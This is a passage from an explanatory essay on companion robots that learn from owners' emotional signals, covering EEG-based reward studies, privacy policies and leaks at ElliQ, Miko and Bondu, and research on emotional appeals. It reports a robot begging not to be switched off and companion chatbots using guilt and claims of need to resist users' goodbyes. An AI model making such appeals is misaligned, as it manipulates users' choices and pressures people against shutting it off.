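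They designed the system for factories, where an employer can require workers to wear a headset. The task also limits the damage from a bad reading, because Rᵀ keeps the robot building towers whatever the headset reading, and Rᴴ mainly determines which blocks it uses. If a companion robot's only job is to please its owner, Rᴴ is its entire reward, and every headset error directly affects its behaviour.

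*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) describes a robot that is closer to a companion. Software classifies the player's facial expression as angry, happy or neutral and records physiological arousal as present or absent. The robot then chooses its own facial expression. Its reward has two parts, each between −1 and 1. The first is +1 when the player is losing and −1 when the player is winning, to keep the game challenging. The second depends on the player's emotional response, so the total reward is highest when the player is losing but still enjoying the game.

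Fitbot is a robot built into clothing, with an EEG sensor in the cap. *Wearable Affective Robot* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents it as an affectionate companion that can recognise 21 emotions. But the emotional data in the experiment were mainly recordings of the user's voice. The sensor has a single channel, and the only EEG result in the paper is that it detected 17 of 20 blinks, which EEG researchers usually remove as interference.

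The most recent robot studies use a more specific signal, the error-related potential, which is a characteristic response the brain produces when a person sees something go wrong. EEG can detect it without the person pressing a button or speaking. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used it to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects around it. A program estimated the probability p that a watching human would have perceived an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p on top of its task rewards.

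By the last third of training, the robot arm trained with brain signals succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm rewarded only for finishing, and penalised for collisions, never succeeded, while one with detailed rewards written by engineers succeeded in 54%. The program recognised error signals correctly 70% to 90% of the time for most people, so even fairly unreliable readings were useful. However, the brain signals came from stored recordings of 12 people watching a different robot, not from people watching this arm learn.

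A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), varied the weight given to the brain signal. A simulated arm succeeded 22% of the time when it ignored the signal, 37% at a weight of 0.3 and only 14% at 0.5, although results varied a great deal between runs. The heavier weight probably amplified noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious. At that weight, the arm had the fewest collisions, partly because it attempted less. A companion robot that gave too much weight to signs of disapproval might become timid in the same way.

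### Noticing a mistake is not feeling affection

Detecting from brain signals that someone is fond of a robot is much harder than detecting that they have just thought "that was a mistake." An error signal follows a particular event after a short, fairly predictable delay, so software can search for it in a specific part of the recording. The experimenter also knows whether the robot really made a mistake and can use that to train the software. Affection grows over months, so there is no specific moment to search for. The brain signal was supposed to make asking the owner unnecessary, but asking is the only practical way to check whether a reading of affection is right.

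The absence of an error signal isn't much help either. If the reward is 1 − p, an owner who adores the robot and one who has stopped paying attention to it can both produce a perfect score, because neither notices anything wrong.

Software has more trouble detecting a person's brain response to an error when a real robot makes it. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* (Alimardani and Hiraki, 2020) describes an experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng in which people pressed an arrow key and then watched a robot turn its head in a random direction. Software recognised the error signal with 69% accuracy, compared with 90% when a cursor on a screen made the wrong move. The follow-up study used recordings from this work to train its simulated arm, so the arm learned to avoid obstacles from the brain responses of people watching a robot turn its head the wrong way.

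Alimardani and Hiraki searched for studies in which software read a person's mental state from EEG during interaction with a physical robot. They found ten, of which six used error signals and only one, by Shao and colleagues, classified emotions. In that study, a robot exercise coach judged whether people's feelings were positive or negative, with 71% accuracy, and responded accordingly. Participants liked the coach, but the study had no comparison group, so they may just have enjoyed the novelty of exercising with a robot.

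A robot can use brain signals to win back someone's attention without identifying their emotions. Szafir and Mutlu had a humanoid robot tell students a story while it monitored their EEG. When their attention dropped below a set level, the robot spoke louder, made more eye contact or nodded. These students remembered the story better than others whose robot did the same things at random times, and the women among them also rated the robot more highly for motivation and rapport. This helped the students because they were there to listen, but an owner who is losing interest because it is time for bed might prefer to be left alone.

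Researchers have tried at least once to train a robot on people's feelings. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) cites an "affect-driven" system that used EEG to learn robot behaviour meant to cause fewer negative feelings. This is much closer to Levy's goal than error correction is, though reducing annoyance is still easier to define than increasing love.

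### A robot that squirms to find out how its owner feels

A companion robot could also look for emotional feedback without a headset. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) imagine a soft robot, covered in touch sensors, that takes the place of a cat for older people who can't look after a live one. They have not built it, but use it to illustrate active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcome of each possible action and avoids outcomes that are both unexpected and undesirable.

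The robot's designers would first specify which of its owner's emotional states it should prefer. Happy and relaxed states would get a high probability, while sadness, anger and agitation would get a probability close to zero. The robot would also need a model of how its movements affect the owner's feelings, and another of how those feelings show up at its sensors. It could then score each action roughly as follows:

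value of an action = expected progress towards preferred states + expected information

The second term separates this robot from Levy's. Sometimes the best action does nothing for the owner but shows the robot how they feel, or whether they are there. Murray-Smith and colleagues summarise one such action as "squirm and see if something happens".

The robot would squirm most when it was least sure of its owner's mood. Suppose, for simplicity, that it considers only whether the owner is content or upset. If it thinks the two are equally likely, finding out gives it one bit of information. If it is already 95% sure that the owner is content, finding out gives it only about 0.29 bits on average, and moving gently to keep the owner comfortable will probably score higher than squirming.

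This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and real cats do something similar, but it means provoking people to measure them. Murray-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a very strong movement could give the robot a lot of information while distressing its owner, so the robot has to predict how its experiments will feel to the owner. That is harder because emotions respond slowly. A robot that sees no reaction and immediately moves more vigorously can provoke too strong a reaction, much as someone who keeps turning up a slow shower gets scalded.

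The preferred states also need careful thought, even though they are simple to specify mathematically. A robot that gives sadness a probability near zero will treat it as something to correct. But a widow looking through old photographs may be sad and not want to be cheered up.

### Why body signals are hard to translate into feelings

Using body or brain signals as feedback assumes that a robot can infer feelings from measurements. Alimardani and Hiraki give a good reason to try, which is that people can control their faces and voices to some extent, while body and brain signals contain reactions that are harder to control. These signals can still be hard to interpret, though.

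Movement is the first difficulty, because the electrical signals that reach the scalp are weak and muscle activity easily obscures them. Most EEG studies therefore tell people to relax and avoid unnecessary movement, but owners are supposed to pick up, stroke and talk to a companion robot. Cheaper wireless headsets take less time to put on but are often less precise. An owner would also have to be willing to wear a headset at home every evening.

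Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) may offer a compromise. It shines light through the scalp to track changes in blood flow, so it measures something similar to fMRI but with wearable equipment. According to Alimardani and Hiraki, Strait and Scheutz have used it to study whether people find a robot's appearance likeable or eerie. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores using fNIRS to train learning systems, but it relates the signal to how well the system performs, which again concerns competence rather than affection.

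Simpler wearables measure heart rate or sweating, which mostly reflect arousal, meaning how worked up someone is. An owner's heart may speed up because the robot has come to greet them or because it is about to roll down the stairs. Researchers often add a second dimension, valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. If the software can measure valence, it can tell delight from alarm, but not anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and intense. That difference matters because a robot should probably back away from an angry owner but stay with a frightened one.

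The link between a brain signal and a reported mood can also be very weak. In *Robot-Assisted Mindfulness Practice*, Alimardani, Kemmeren and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG from 28 people who spent six minutes with the humanoid robot Pepper. Half followed its meditation instructions, while the other half listened to it talk about mindfulness. Recording conditions were nearly ideal, as participants sat in a shielded room with their eyes closed and conductive gel under the sensors. Mood improved overall, with no clear difference between the two groups.

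The researchers then tested a popular idea, that the balance of activity between the left and right sides of the brain reflects how positive someone feels. They compared changes in this balance with changes in mood across five brain regions, five frequency bands and two groups, a total of 50 comparisons. Two were statistically significant, but at the usual 5% threshold we would expect two or three from chance alone. Although people felt better, the EEG measure did not reliably reflect the change.

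Laboratory results may also fail to carry over to the home. *OpenZilo* (2026), which presents a smart ring for controlling robots, cites evidence that fall detectors developed with staged falls did worse on real ones. Feelings are much less clear-cut than falls, and temperature also affects the body signals these devices measure. *OpenZilo* concludes that connecting inferences from these signals to a robot's behaviour needs further evaluation. Menik and Jayalath list body measurements among the signals a future robotic pet could use, alongside the owner's face, speech and movement. Combining several sources should help, provided their errors don't coincide.

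Breathing is a promising exception, because a robot can respond to it without interpreting it. *Breathe with Me* (Wald, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier huggable robots that sense a person's breathing and try to slow it. Others first match the person's rhythm and then gradually slow their own. Such a robot can measure its target directly, in breaths per minute, and check within moments whether its method is working. The person can also notice the change and breathe differently.

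In an experiment by Wald and colleagues, 26 people operated a robot arm that rose and fell slightly as it moved. They felt more strongly that the arm was part of their body when this motion followed their own breathing than when it followed a recording of someone else's. This shows that a body signal can change how someone relates to a machine even if no software tries to work out what they feel. However, the arm was not a companion robot, and feeling that it is part of one's body is different from feeling affection for it.

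### How much does a noisy reading slow the robot down?

Suppose a robot can purr or dance for its owner. Purring pleases the owner 60% of the time and dancing 50% of the time, but the robot doesn't know this and has to find out by trying both. These numbers are invented. A standard formula gives the number of trials of each behaviour that it needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

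Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 gives the robot at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size. With perfect readings, the robot needs about 385 trials of each behaviour.

Now suppose the robot reads its owner's pleasure correctly only 70% of the time, about as accurately as the emotion-reading exercise coach. Purring pleases the owner 60% of the time, so the robot correctly records pleasure in 42% of trials (70% of 60%) and wrongly records it in another 12% (30% of the other 40%). It therefore records purring as a success 54% of the time. The same calculation for dancing gives 50%. The gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, and because the formula squares the gap, the robot needs more than six times as many trials.

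| Accuracy of the reading | Success the robot sees (purring / dancing) | Trials needed of each | Time at ten of each a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 60% / 50% | 385 | 39 days |
| 90% | 58% / 50% | 605 | 2 months |
| 80% | 56% / 50% | 1,080 | 3.5 months |
| 70% | 54% / 50% | 2,450 | 8 months |
| 60% | 52% / 50% | 9,800 | 2.7 years |

A robot could start to favour purring before it met this standard if its maker accepted more wrong guesses. But an owner's tastes will change over the course of 2,450 purrs. A robot that learns from one owner through a poor sensor will probably be slow to find subtle differences between behaviours, and often wrong about them. It might still learn quickly that its owner hates being woken at five in the morning, because large differences are much easier to find.

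The noise protects owners less if the maker combines data from many homes. A thousand robots that each tried both behaviours once a day would collect 2,450 trials of each in under three days. The combined data would show which behaviour pleases the average owner more, and the maker could then add it to every robot.

More data doesn't help when the errors favour one behaviour. Suppose that dancing pleases the owner half the time and startles them the other half. The sensor correctly recognises 70% of the pleasure but misreads 60% of the frights as pleasure. Dancing then appears to succeed in 35% + 30% = 65% of trials, compared with 54% for purring, so the robot learns to dance. Extra trials would only make it more confident in that choice, and its maker would have to ask owners how they felt to discover the mistake.

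## What would such a robot have to record, and who could see it?

To learn whether purring cheers its owner up, a robot has to estimate the owner's mood before and after it purrs, with enough context to separate its own effect from other causes. Each record therefore needs at least the time, who was in the room, the owner's apparent mood, what the robot did and what followed. The robot also needs records of similar moments when it did nothing, because many bad moods lift by themselves.

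The robot would need many of these records to learn. If the robot in the earlier example filmed one minute before and one minute after each of its 2,450 purrs and 2,450 dances, it would collect about 163 hours of footage in eight months. To learn separately what works when the owner is alone and when they have company, it would need roughly twice as many trials. Its cameras and microphones would also have to run between trials to detect when its owner sat down looking miserable.

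The robot would have to keep only its estimates of how well each action works, for example that leaning against the owner's leg works best when they come home late. It could delete each video as soon as it had turned it into a number, because the learning rule uses only the old estimate and the latest result. A table of such estimates takes up very little space and contains no pictures, but someone who wanted to influence the owner would probably find it more useful than the videos.

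### What two robots on sale collect

ElliQ, the desktop robot for older adults, uses cameras and microphones to detect whether its owner is nearby, partly to help it "consider whether to initiate communication", according to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025). The company may collect text, audio and video of conversations, as well as the owner's location, sleeping habits, food preferences, medication and blood pressure. It also logs how long the owner interacts with ElliQ and how quickly they respond. A feedback loop designed to make an owner fonder of the robot would need these last two measurements, although the policy doesn't establish that ElliQ uses them this way.

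Miko's *Privacy policy* (2026) covers two children's robots, Miko 3 and Miko Mini. The company may collect data on a user's face, voice and "emotional states", and the robot maps the space it moves through. It listens continually for the words "Hey, Miko" and keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops talking. Miko also records how often and for how long people use its services.

Miko's policy does not explain what the company means by emotional states. It gives the same two reasons for collecting face, voice and emotional data: secure login and a better experience. Its schedule for deleting children's data covers voice commands, photos, game scores and other data, but has no entry for emotions. A retail listing on Fynd advertises that Miko 3 "identifies, recollects, and remembers the child's moods". In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), US senators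 Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked the company what emotional data it collects and how it uses them. Miko updated its policy the next month and kept the phrase, still without explaining it.

### What the records could reveal

Months of logs can show changes in a person that a single day's log would miss. If an owner answers more slowly than last spring, sleeps badly and has stopped mentioning a close friend, they may be ill, grieving or lonely. That inference could easily be wrong because software reads emotions poorly, but a company or relative might act on it anyway. ElliQ already supports such long-term tracking. The Robot Report describes an "independence curve" for each user that can go to long-term care providers or to Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

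A manipulative company would most like to know when an owner is easiest to influence. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people told a robot in a therapeutic setting more about their personal lives when they felt stressed, lonely or low. A robot that records when its owner talks most might therefore identify the evenings when they are vulnerable, without any emotion-reading software.

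In Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us*, the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog expects home robots to know in much more detail than websites do what appeals to people and which of their biases are easy to exploit. Neither Intuition Robotics nor Miko describes using its records in this way. But Intuition Robotics' policy allows it to use personal information to personalise promotional messages, and doesn't rule out timing them by the owner's mood.

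### From the microphone to the model supplier

Suppose a child tells a Miko robot that her grandmother is in hospital. The robot recognises its wake words on the device, but may send the recording to Miko's servers to be converted into text. Miko's outside suppliers include speech-to-text companies. Miko says it deletes the recording immediately after transcription.

The child's words can then become part of a prompt, the text an AI model receives before it replies. Miko says it doesn't keep prompts after handling the request, but it does save transcripts of the conversation, "without Personal Data", until the account is deleted or expires. Removing a name may not make a conversation anonymous, because a neighbour could identify the family from a sentence about a grandmother, her illness and a named hospital.

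Miko's policy refers to "various models" without naming their suppliers, so parents can't look up those suppliers' privacy policies. The senators had also asked about the suppliers. Intuition Robotics uses outside companies to store ElliQ's data and analyse how people use the robot. Its policy generally limits them to the work it hired them for, but another clause lets some vendors use information for "their internal purposes" under their own terms.

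### Who may gain access

Under the two policies, the following people and organisations may receive data:

| Recipient | ElliQ | Miko |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors | Hosting, analytics and other suppliers | Speech-to-text, customer service and other suppliers |
| Advertisers | Anonymised information | Data about visitors to Miko's website; Miko rules out targeted advertising based on children's data |
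| Relatives and carers | Activity, medication and relevant health information | Parents get reports on the child's use and progress |
| Police | Information the company believes it must or should disclose, with or without telling the owner | Information the company believes it must or should disclose |
| A buyer of the company | Customer data, with notice to owners | Customer data, including after a bankruptcy |

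Intuition Robotics offers a service that lets carers, including relatives, follow an owner's health and activity and set goals for ElliQ to promote. The Verge Today describes this as feeling less intrusive than a camera or sensor, although Intuition Robotics lists two cameras among ElliQ's parts. A father may be glad that his daughter can see whether he has taken his tablets. He may also talk to the robot about her, and he needs to know which of those conversations she can see. Intuition Robotics says it may disclose relevant health information, without prior authorisation, to relatives involved in an owner's care.

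Owners could also overestimate their legal protection. Intuition Robotics describes itself on its website as compliant with HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of medical records. But according to its privacy policy, HIPAA doesn't apply to ElliQ's services, and the company makes its "best reasonable efforts" to follow it voluntarily.

People's willingness to confide in a robot may depend on who provides it. Axelsson and colleagues held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach people on their wellbeing. Participants in a group of four academics said they wouldn't use such a robot if their employer could see the data, and worried about having to "perform a type of wellness" for it. They thought a robot from a healthcare provider might be different. The group was small and the product hypothetical, but the concern also applies to a care home that supplies a robot and decides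 how much help each resident needs.

### Two leaks in early 2026

In January 2026 two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that anyone with a Google account could log in to a web portal run by Bondu, which makes a talking stuffed toy for children aged three to nine. The portal contained more than 50,000 conversation transcripts, as well as children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, and the names of their relatives. In a letter to Bondu's chief executive, Senator Maggie Hassan (2026) described the findings and pointed out that the company's website promised to limit access to authorised core team members who needed it. One of the researchers said the whole team had access because everyone shared customer support work.

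Bondu closed the portal quickly and says it found no evidence of misuse by anyone else, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. A companion robot that talks through an online service produces the same kind of transcript as Bondu's toy, even though the toy isn't a robot that moves around a home.

The second leak did involve a companion robot. Staff for Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the robot's spoken replies. There were thousands of them, possibly tens of thousands, going back to December 2025. Senator Blumenthal's office reports in *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data* that the replies often included names and details of conversations. Miko took them down after receiving the senators'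 letter.

Miko tells parents in its *Safety, Privacy & Responsible AI* that "No voice recordings are stored." That could be true of the children's voices, since the leaked recordings were of the robot. But a companion robot is supposed to show that it has been listening, so its replies tend to repeat what the child said. If it tells a child by name that it is sorry to hear about her grandmother, a stranger with the recording can learn the child's name and that something has happened to her grandmother.

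### Why people tell robots so much

These leaks matter more because people may tell a robot things they wouldn't type into a form. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a social robot that persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets", but the experiment it cites used computers, not robots. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that people's willingness to reveal intimate information through a computer depended on whether the computer disclosed something too and on the sequence of the exchange. A second experiment found evidence that such exchanges could affect how people later behaved as consumers.

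Park, Lee and Yoon found a similar effect with a software agent. When the agent disclosed more intimate things, participants did too, but they liked and trusted it less. Participants expected to grow closer in the long run to an agent that kept its disclosures general. A maker that wants owners to stay attached to its robot for years therefore has some reason to limit how much the robot discloses early on.

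Researchers tried a similar exchange with Boxie, a small robot from MIT. Reben and Paradiso designed it to look like a lost child, with a large head and big, widely spaced eyes, one of which contained a camera (*A Mobile Interactive Robot for Gathering Structured Social Video*, 2011). It wandered around a building, squirmed when it got stuck and asked people about themselves and the place they were in. When they told it about themselves, it told them something about itself. They pressed a button on its head to move to the next question. According to MIT Media Lab's *Boxie*, people got no advance notice and didn't know what the robot was for.

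Reben and Paradiso report much more modest results for Boxie than the "seemingly unlimited access" to personal information that Berzuk and colleagues say it obtained. Only 30% of encounters were complete, and many people walked away within a minute. Some of those who left early had also handled the robot roughly. After a week it had 50 clips, about an hour of video, of which roughly a third was usable. Boxie did get strangers to talk on camera, but the experiment didn't compare it with a plain camera, so we can't tell how much its cuteness helped.

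There is better evidence that a robot's body affects how much people disclose. Axelsson and colleagues cite a comparison in which people disclosed more to a robot than to a smart speaker during a wellbeing exercise. *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog, 2015) cites research in which children told robots secrets that they would not tell their parents or teachers. The robots appeared to act by themselves, but people were controlling them remotely. A child with a connected robot at home can also mistakenly believe that only the robot is listening.

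### Closed eyes and working cameras

People look at each other's eyes to judge who is watching them, and someone who turns away or closes their eyes usually can't see much. A robot's eyes may have nothing to do with its vision. Berzuk and colleagues point out that a robot can close its eyes to signal that it isn't watching while cameras elsewhere on its body keep recording. The camera on KATA Friends is in its nose, so closed eyelids wouldn't show that the camera was off. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a commentary on robots and privacy, gives the more extreme example of thermal sensors that can see through walls, which owners can't protect themselves from if they don't know the sensors are there.

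ElliQ has a ring of light that shows when its microphone is on. The light is a more reliable signal than a pair of eyelids if people know what it means, but the privacy policy mentions no equivalent light for the cameras. Miko supplies a cover for its robot's camera. The cover works whatever the software is doing, and a child can see whether it is in place, but it doesn't affect the microphone, so a robot with its camera covered can still pick up sound.

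### Visitors and family who never agreed

Owners usually put ElliQ in the room where they spend most of their time, such as the living room or kitchen, according to Intuition Robotics. They also entertain guests there. A neighbour who comes in for coffee and talks about her divorce has not accepted the robot's terms and may not know that it has a microphone. Even relatives who never visit can appear in ElliQ's records, because registration may include details of family members.

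Miko warns that its robot may capture the voices of people nearby, and makes the owner responsible for telling visitors and obtaining any consent the law requires. This is convenient for the company, but few parents will ask every visiting child's parents for consent. Hassan asked Bondu what protection it offers children who talk to a toy that belongs to another family.

A robot that adapts to its owner has to distinguish the owner from visitors. If two people are laughing on the sofa, it has to identify the owner before it can judge whether its dance worked. It could ignore everyone it doesn't recognise, but it would still have to examine their faces or voices first. To learn how its owner behaves around a sister, it has to recognise the sister too.

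### When the owner dies or the company closes

An older owner may die before their companion robot stops working. Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, says "We don't know the answers" and is asking older people what should then happen to the robot and the secrets it holds.

ElliQ's privacy policy has no clause on death. Intuition Robotics keeps personal information for at least six years after someone stops using the robot, unless they withdraw consent, which a dead owner can't do. A son who inherits the robot might want to hear his mother's stories again, but he might also find out what she said about him. The conversations may also include information about other people, who could want it deleted.

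The company can also fail while a robot's owners are still alive, as Embodied did. According to Longreads, its Moxie robots depended on servers it could no longer pay for, but recordings aren't automatically deleted when a robot stops working. Another company, Moxie Robots, now handles health data from the robot under its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Notice* (2025). We can't tell from this whether it obtained any of Embodied's old recordings, but families can end up dealing with a different company from the one they trusted.

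Miko's policy allows it to sell or transfer customer information in a bankruptcy. A failing robot maker may have few things left to sell besides its records of what thousands of people enjoy, fear and respond to.

### How far do local processing and deletion help?

A companion robot doesn't have to send everything to its maker, and that is the best reply to these worries. Miko says its robots learn to recognise faces and wake words entirely on the device, and UBTech says the U1 stores user data entirely on the device. If recordings never leave the robot, the maker's staff can't browse them, a badly secured portal can't expose them, and a buyer of the company doesn't acquire them. Some robots also need very little data. *Promises, Promises* (Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) examined four companion robots, including Eilik, a $139 desktop robot that responds to touch and has no app or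 voice control. Its owner can't have a conversation with it, but some people will be happy with that.

Local processing protects owners' privacy much better than it protects them from manipulation. A robot can use what it has learned about its owner even if nobody else sees the data. Its maker could send out an update that rewards longer conversations without knowing which owners respond to guilt and which to flattery, because each robot would use its own private record of what works on its owner.

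Deletion helps with old recordings, especially when it is automatic. Miko promises to delete a child's information within 45 days of a verified request from a parent. Its policy on abandoned accounts is less clear. Miko treats an account as inactive after 24 months without use. In one place it says it deletes the child's profile 24 months after that, which would be four years after the last use, but elsewhere it suggests that it deletes the profile at the end of the first 24 months.

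Removing someone's data from a model trained on it is much harder than deleting the stored data. Axelsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that this may make Europe's legal "right to be forgotten" impossible to fulfil in some AI systems. Miko avoids part of the problem by not training AI models on children's personal data. Intuition Robotics has used data from real interactions to improve ElliQ, according to The Robot Report, and deleting one owner's conversations wouldn't necessarily undo those improvements.

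For frail people who live alone, there is also a good argument for recording more. ElliQ can use its camera to assess a person's balance and risk of falling, which could prompt them to get help before they break a hip. But this doesn't justify keeping everything the robot sees, because a balance test takes a few minutes and the robot could send the result to a doctor or daughter without storing that morning's conversation. Gradual decline is a harder case, because slower answers or missed meals may be meaningful only when compared with several months of earlier records. An owner might reasonably accept that much monitoring to get an early warning, but refuse to let the company use the records to work out how to keep them talking.

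## Do emotional appeals by machines change what people do?

In experiments, emotional appeals by machines have often changed what people do, at least for a few seconds or minutes. But the robot studies are small, and the largest experiments used chatbots.

### Begging not to be switched off

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested a direct plea from a robot in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, a study at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. The 85 participants, almost all students and about 23 years old on average, each spent around ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. They thought they were helping to test a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies.

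Nao joked with some participants and talked about itself, claiming for example that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. It stuck to the task with others. Afterwards, a voice from a loudspeaker told everyone that they could switch the robot off if they liked. About half of them then heard Nao say "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared it would never get light again. It stayed silent for the rest.

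Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched Nao off after hearing the plea waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who hadn't heard it.

Most of that delay came from people whose robot had stuck to the task. They hesitated for an average of 14.4 seconds after the plea, compared with 6.2 seconds for people with the chatty robot. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the reverse, and they suggest that people struggled to make sense of an emotional outburst from a robot that had been businesslike until then. The hesitation may therefore reflect confusion more than sympathy. Times in that group also varied so much that a few very slow people could have raised the average. The averages also leave out everyone who never tried to switch Nao off, who were presumably the people the plea affected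 most.

The decision to leave Nao on is better evidence. Fourteen people left it on, and they could give more than one reason. The most common was pity for the robot, which eight people mentioned. Six didn't want to act against its will, three said they had simply been free to choose, two were curious whether it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its behaviour.

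Participants liked the chatty Nao better, and those who liked it more felt more stress after the switching-off episode. But only the plea clearly affected whether they switched the robot off, and chattiness made no significant difference.

Participants could easily have granted the request, since they had no particular reason to switch the robot off, but 70% of those who heard the plea switched it off anyway. Sympathy seems to have even less effect when somebody gives firm instructions. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues told people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Everyone went up to the maximum despite showing compassion for the robot, whereas 40% had done so in the matching experiment with a human "victim". In another study, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer.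 An owner at bedtime is more like the Duisburg-Essen students, because nobody is giving orders and five more minutes with the robot seem a small concession.

### Guilt without belief

People may feel bad about hurting a robot even if they don't believe it suffers. Marieke Wieringa studied responses to violence against robots for a doctorate at Radboud University in the Netherlands, partly by showing people videos. People felt guiltier about mistreating a robot when it could pretend to be in distress, according to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot*. Wieringa warns that companies could exploit this compassion once they find a way to profit from it.

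In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier experiments in which people saw someone harm a robot on purpose. They measured people's beliefs about the robot rather than their guilt. As before, people thought the robot had a greater capacity for pain when someone had harmed it. But the researchers found no evidence that this effect was stronger for a robot that could detect and simulate emotions.

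These results suggest that a robot's cries can make people feel guilty without convincing them that it is in pain. However, the guilt is self-reported, and feeling guilty doesn't always lead people to act.

### Four weeks with an expressive robot

Most companion robots express emotion more mildly than Nao did. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) examined whether mild expressiveness makes people attached, using the humanoid robot Pepper at two retirement villages. The analysis covered 14 residents aged 61 to 90, who each had eight sessions over four weeks. In each session, Pepper spent five to eight minutes teaching them about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds.

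Ten residents had four sessions with an expressive Pepper and four with a neutral one, in either order. The other four residents met only the neutral version. When the expressive version was "happy", it spoke faster and at a higher pitch, with its chin up and larger arm movements. It did the opposite when it was "sad".

The ten residents who met both versions became no more attached to the expressive one, and their opinions of the two did not differ significantly. Compared with the group of four, they saw Pepper as more of a social being and agreed more strongly with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". But with so few people and so many questions, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

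Residents' attachment to Pepper was mostly low to medium, and they reported feeling less emotionally affected by it over time. Two had high attachment scores throughout, and both had met the expressive version. Four said at the end that they would miss Pepper, but two of them had low attachment scores, so the questionnaire may have missed some of their attachment.

This is mildly reassuring about expressive robots, but it provides little evidence about manipulation. Van Maris and colleagues deliberately kept the emotional displays weak and did not use them to get a reaction. Pepper never asked a resident to stay, and the results concern what residents thought and felt rather than what they did. Each resident spent about an hour in total with Pepper. Van Maris's later thesis, *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots* (2021), also includes surveys and laboratory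 experiments. It concludes that emotional deception and attachment may have occurred but had little impact on users.

### Does a body make an appeal stronger?

Berzuk and colleagues review several experiments comparing robots with characters on a screen. They report that people can be more compliant with a physical robot's requests, and that they treat it as more socially present. People also express more sympathy for a robot in a distressing situation than for a virtual character in the same position. They respond more emotionally to a robot in the room than to a live video of one, perhaps because it looks bigger in person.

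A robot's words can also affect what people do. Berzuk and colleagues cite a case in which people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it followed a script matched to their cultural background. They also mention people who poured orange juice over a plant because a robot suggested it, though that looks more like obedience than a response to emotion.

The comparisons all point in the same direction, but Berzuk and colleagues don't say how large the differences were, and they overstated Boxie's success. We can reasonably expect an appeal to work somewhat better from a robot than from a phone, but we have no good basis here for saying how much.

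### How often do companion apps resist a goodbye?

The most detailed evidence about farewells comes from companion chatbots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of recorded real conversations with three chatbots contained a farewell. People were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations.

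De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular companion apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and judged which were manipulative. They classed 59% of replies as manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. They found none for Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation.

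The study's best-known figure, 37%, excludes Flourish. In the other five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. With Flourish included, the share is 31% of 1,200. Both figures weight every app equally, however many people use it, so neither is the share of users' goodbyes that get a manipulative reply. No human user sent the 1,200 messages, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

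The definition was also fairly broad. The most common tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", and whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Without that category, the share of replies counted as manipulative across the five apps falls from 37% to about 25%. Some of the remaining replies are much harder to defend, such as those in which the companion claimed to need the user or described physically holding them back.

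### Why a hint works better than a plea

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot they built on GPT-4. Everyone then had to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave immediately or chat for up to ten more minutes.

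In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one. They then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the averages from both experiments.

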